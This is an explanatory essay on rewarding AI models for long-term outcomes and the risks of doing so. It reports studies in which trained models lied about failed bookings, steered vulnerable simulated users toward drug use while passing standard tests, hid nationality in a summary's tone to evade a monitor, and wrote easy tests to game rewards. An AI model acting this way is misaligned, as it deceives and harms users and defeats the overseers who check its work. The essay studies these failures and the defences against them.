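| His views at each moment | −100, +100, +100 | +100 |
| His final views | +100, +100, +100 | +300 |

A rating that people give afterwards resembles the last row, where the AI has the strongest reason to change Bob's mind. Liang and colleagues' hindsight method removed the reward for lying about a television, but the requirements of the customers in their study never changed.

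Using only a person's original views also has a drawback. A therapy chatbot that did so would keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the user had begun to question. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns more generally that systems tied to past preferences will suit people less and less as those people and their society change.

Training on shorter-term rewards helps only partly, because it rules out slow forms of influence but not clickbait, which attracts attention at once and loses trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which views should count, and found that each could encourage objectionable influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. The most careful rule rejects any behaviour that some version of the person would rate below the AI doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

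Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that such influence can emerge in training. They repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users couldn't see when a booking tool had failed, and the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The researchers assumed that those who went ahead would enjoy it at first and give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, but it comes closest to rewarding an outcome, since some ratings came after the user had acted.

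The models could also single out vulnerable people. In a therapy setting, only 2% of simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better and stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

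Later work rewarded models for people's choices instead of their ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media readers. When real people compared one model's product descriptions from before and after training, they preferred the later ones 56% of the time. The share of its descriptions that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Across all the tasks, harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, usually by a few percentage points or less. The exception was one model's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training. Rewarding choices therefore seems to make deception more likely but not inevitable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites studies in which rewarding models for convincing users made them more persuasive.

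Developers can reduce the risk that an assistant learns to mislead its user if they reward results that do not depend on the user's opinion, such as an exam grade or a tribunal's decision. But the assistant might then learn to mislead someone else. If it writes a letter that exaggerates a client's symptoms and she wins her appeal, training would reward the exaggeration.

Another approach is to limit the influence itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences, compared with a baseline. Education is supposed to change people, so the baseline for a tutoring program might be the change a human tutor would cause. A randomised trial can estimate the average difference between students taught by the AI and students taught by people, although nobody can observe how one student would have developed with a different tutor.

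Developers can also test for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the US, the UK and India that measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed. Evaluators need both measures because manipulative tactics may fail, and people may change their minds for good reasons.

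### Plans that nobody has checked

A model rewarded for a result many steps away can learn a sequence of actions that works for reasons no one has examined. In *The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue for judging the model's method instead. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

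An AI business adviser could be trained on outcomes, by rewarding decisions that later made money, or on process, by rewarding decisions that a well-equipped human supervisor judged sound in advance. Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer training on process. It works for questions where results arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over several decades, and it gives the model no measured result to game.

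In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change what each action earns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model chooses an action to maximise

reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

With MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, it maximises

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

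The overseer considers where the step is likely to lead, so the model can still learn to plan ahead. But the model gains nothing from setting up a later reward through steps the overseer would not recognise as useful.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model to judge loan applications without considering nationality. The model first wrote a summary that left nationality out, then decided from the summary alone. They had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

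With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality covertly in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it stressed how little money she had left after expenses. The monitor did not detect this, and the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. With MONA, the model scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

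In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, so it earned high rewards for bad programs. The MONA-trained model earned lower rewards but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

This protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer with a simulation, in which a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision and the outcome determined the approval. The hidden signals returned, because the summary's tone also influenced the copy. The same problem could affect hindsight feedback and other methods that score an answer by simulating what follows.

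MONA can also discourage good actions whose value an overseer does not foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who judged moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. MONA does not stop a model from gaming a single step either, for example by flattering the user in one reply. Liang and colleagues proposed hindsight feedback for that problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future systems that surpass people, it will be safer to judge steps in advance and deal with flattery by other methods, such as better tools for overseers. They did not recommend MONA for the models available in early 2025. Their tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash and simple simulated worlds, so they do not show how much performance a current agent would lose under MONA.

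The biggest weakness of judging an AI's methods is that overseers can be wrong about which methods work. Doctors in the 1980s had a sensible reason to prescribe drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, and only a trial that counted deaths revealed the harm. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that in image recognition and language, systems trained on results have beaten more structured ones.

They suggest a compromise, in which a predictor of long-term results chooses among actions that all look reasonable to a person. At the charity, a lawyer could reject any draft with a false or unsupported statement, and the surrogate index could choose among the rest. The index would still influence what clients send. The charity could also use each year's tribunal decisions to improve the lawyer's guidelines. That would bring outcomes back into training indirectly, but a person would decide what to learn from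 them.

### Who chooses the outcome

Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to improve her health would refuse, and one trained to do as she asks would place the order. Either response could count as following her wishes, because she made both requests.

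People who favour long-term outcomes argue that obeying each request can leave someone worse off. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who keeps asking whether ambiguous messages from a love interest mean anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can stop the user from facing the likely truth, though no single answer would get a bad rating. A good therapist or mentor would eventually tell the user something unwelcome.

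The case for following requests is that adults are entitled to make their own choices, including unwise ones, and usually know things about their lives that a developer doesn't. If a budgeting assistant is rewarded for increasing users' savings, it may discourage a woman from buying an expensive flight to see her dying father. She has good reason to spend the money, but the reward is based only on how much she saves. People also disagree about what makes a life go well, and a company that trains one answer into an assistant with millions of users has a great deal of influence.

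A developer may also define long-term benefit in a way that suits itself. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that recommendation platforms made a similar shift from pursuing clicks to pursuing "long-term value", but mostly measured that value by whether people kept using the service. This measure can reward the addictive habits that a longer view should discourage.

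Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode designed for long-term well-being, while keeping the ordinary assistant available. Users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks problems through with them, or one that challenges them. If the assistant disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. This answers much of the objection about autonomy. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels would still steer people, and say that companies should audit those too.

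A user's consent justifies less when other people bear the consequences. For example, a user can choose an assistant that always takes her side, but her sister has no say in that choice. Denton and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and according to which values, and who gains or loses.

The charity faces a version of this problem when some clients ask their adviser not to mention a particular diagnosis, even though it might help them win. An assistant trained only on wins would learn to include it anyway. The charity could treat the client's instructions as limits that no reward can override, and use outcomes only to choose among letters that respect them. A client who cares only about winning could still ask for the strongest honest letter.

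### Following people after the conversation

Learning what happened to people requires contacting them or obtaining their records, which can reveal more than the original conversation did. The charity would link a client's medical evidence to a decision about her income, even though she may never have used the assistant herself.

Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up surveys can be biased and intrusive, and recommend making them voluntary and collecting as little as possible. They add that the usual alternative also affects people's lives, since companies already train on measures such as engagement, with little outside scrutiny. This is a fair reply to the view that avoiding follow-up is harmless, but it does not justify collecting data without permission.

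Consent means little unless the charity helps clients equally whether or not they agree to follow-up. The charity should also ask separately about evaluation and training. If a client withdraws from an evaluation, the charity can delete her record and recalculate the result, but removing what a trained model has learned from her case is much harder.

However, voluntary follow-up can bias the measured win rate. Suppose 460 of 1,000 clients win their appeals. If 60% of the winners and 30% of the losers answer a survey, the replies will come from 276 winners and 162 losers, and the win rate will appear to be 63% instead of 46%. An assistant trained on these replies could raise the apparent rate further by discouraging losers from replying. If only 20% of them replied, it would rise to 72% without any more wins. The charity should therefore report how many people in each group replied, and count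 wins from its own case files where it has permission.

Evaluation usually needs much less personal information than training. To compare two versions of the assistant, the charity can match letters to decisions itself and send the supplier only the number of appeals and wins for each version. Training on individual results requires linking each result to the text that preceded it. Replacing names with codes helps, but a letter about a rare illness in a small town may still identify the client.

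Long studies are difficult to run for every model, even with full consent. Denton and colleagues note that diary studies and surveys that follow the same people for months are hard to expand, and that many things besides the AI affect people's lives. A practical compromise is to follow a modest number of volunteers closely, use simpler measures for everyone else, and check regularly that the two still agree.

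### Four levels of use

These risks grow as an outcome has more influence on the model. Anderson and colleagues recommend using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once developers have validated them. The table divides this progression into four levels.

| Use of the outcome | What it can change | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a finished model | The decision to buy or keep it | A fair comparison, missing results and harms |
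| Choose between versions | Which version people receive | Whether the winner still leads on new cases |
| Correct a reward model | What training favours | Whether the corrected scores predict results for the newly trained model |
| Reward the model directly | The model's behaviour | An outcome kept out of training, effects on small groups, and the methods the model uses |

Even when the charity evaluates a finished model, which cannot adapt to the measure, people can change their behavior to improve the results. A supplier might propose a trial only in offices that are already improving, or advisers might turn away difficult cases. Random assignment and a main outcome measure published in advance guard against much of this.

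Choosing between versions by their outcomes adds selection pressure even without any training, because the top version's score is partly due to luck. Suppose the supplier tests ten equally good versions on 800 appeals each, and each has a true win rate of 46%. Chance typically shifts a version's measured win rate by about 1.8 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten results will be about 1.5 times that far above the true rate, at nearly 49%. Retesting the winner on new cases would remove this overestimate.

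A company also needs more than one measure when choosing which model to release. Han and colleagues at Meta suggested using their prediction of heart reactions to block releases that users would like less, but only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the prediction alone would mainly favour a cheerful tone.

The supplier could correct a reward model by comparing the model's scores for past letters with the tribunal's decisions. If long letters score highly but win no more often, the supplier can reduce the credit for length. It then needs to repeat the comparison with letters from the retrained assistant, which may exploit errors in the reward model that didn't matter for the old letters. The conditions for a valid surrogate may also no longer hold.

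A measure is most likely to become unreliable when the model is rewarded for it directly, so the supplier should keep at least one important outcome out of training. A supplier that trains on appeals won could have a lawyer compare a random sample of letters with the case files and count false statements. If wins and false statements both rise, the supplier should stop and find out why. The outcome kept out of training must differ from the one used in it. Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, it counted thumbs-ups, which it had also used in training.

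Averages can also hide harm to a few people, as the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment show. A random sample of 150 conversations has about a 95% chance of including at least one person from a group that small. But the reviewer also has to recognise the harm, and the AI judges in that experiment often missed the subtler cases. Sampling more heavily from people who seem dependent on the assistant or have complained is better. The conversations should come from real use, because a model that treats only certain users badly can do well on a standard test.

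An outcome kept out of training becomes a less independent check each time the supplier uses it to choose between versions. If the supplier trains twenty versions and releases the one with the fewest false statements found in the lawyer's sample, it has selected for letters whose errors that lawyer misses. A different lawyer should do the final check on a new sample, and the supplier should not use that result to choose another version.
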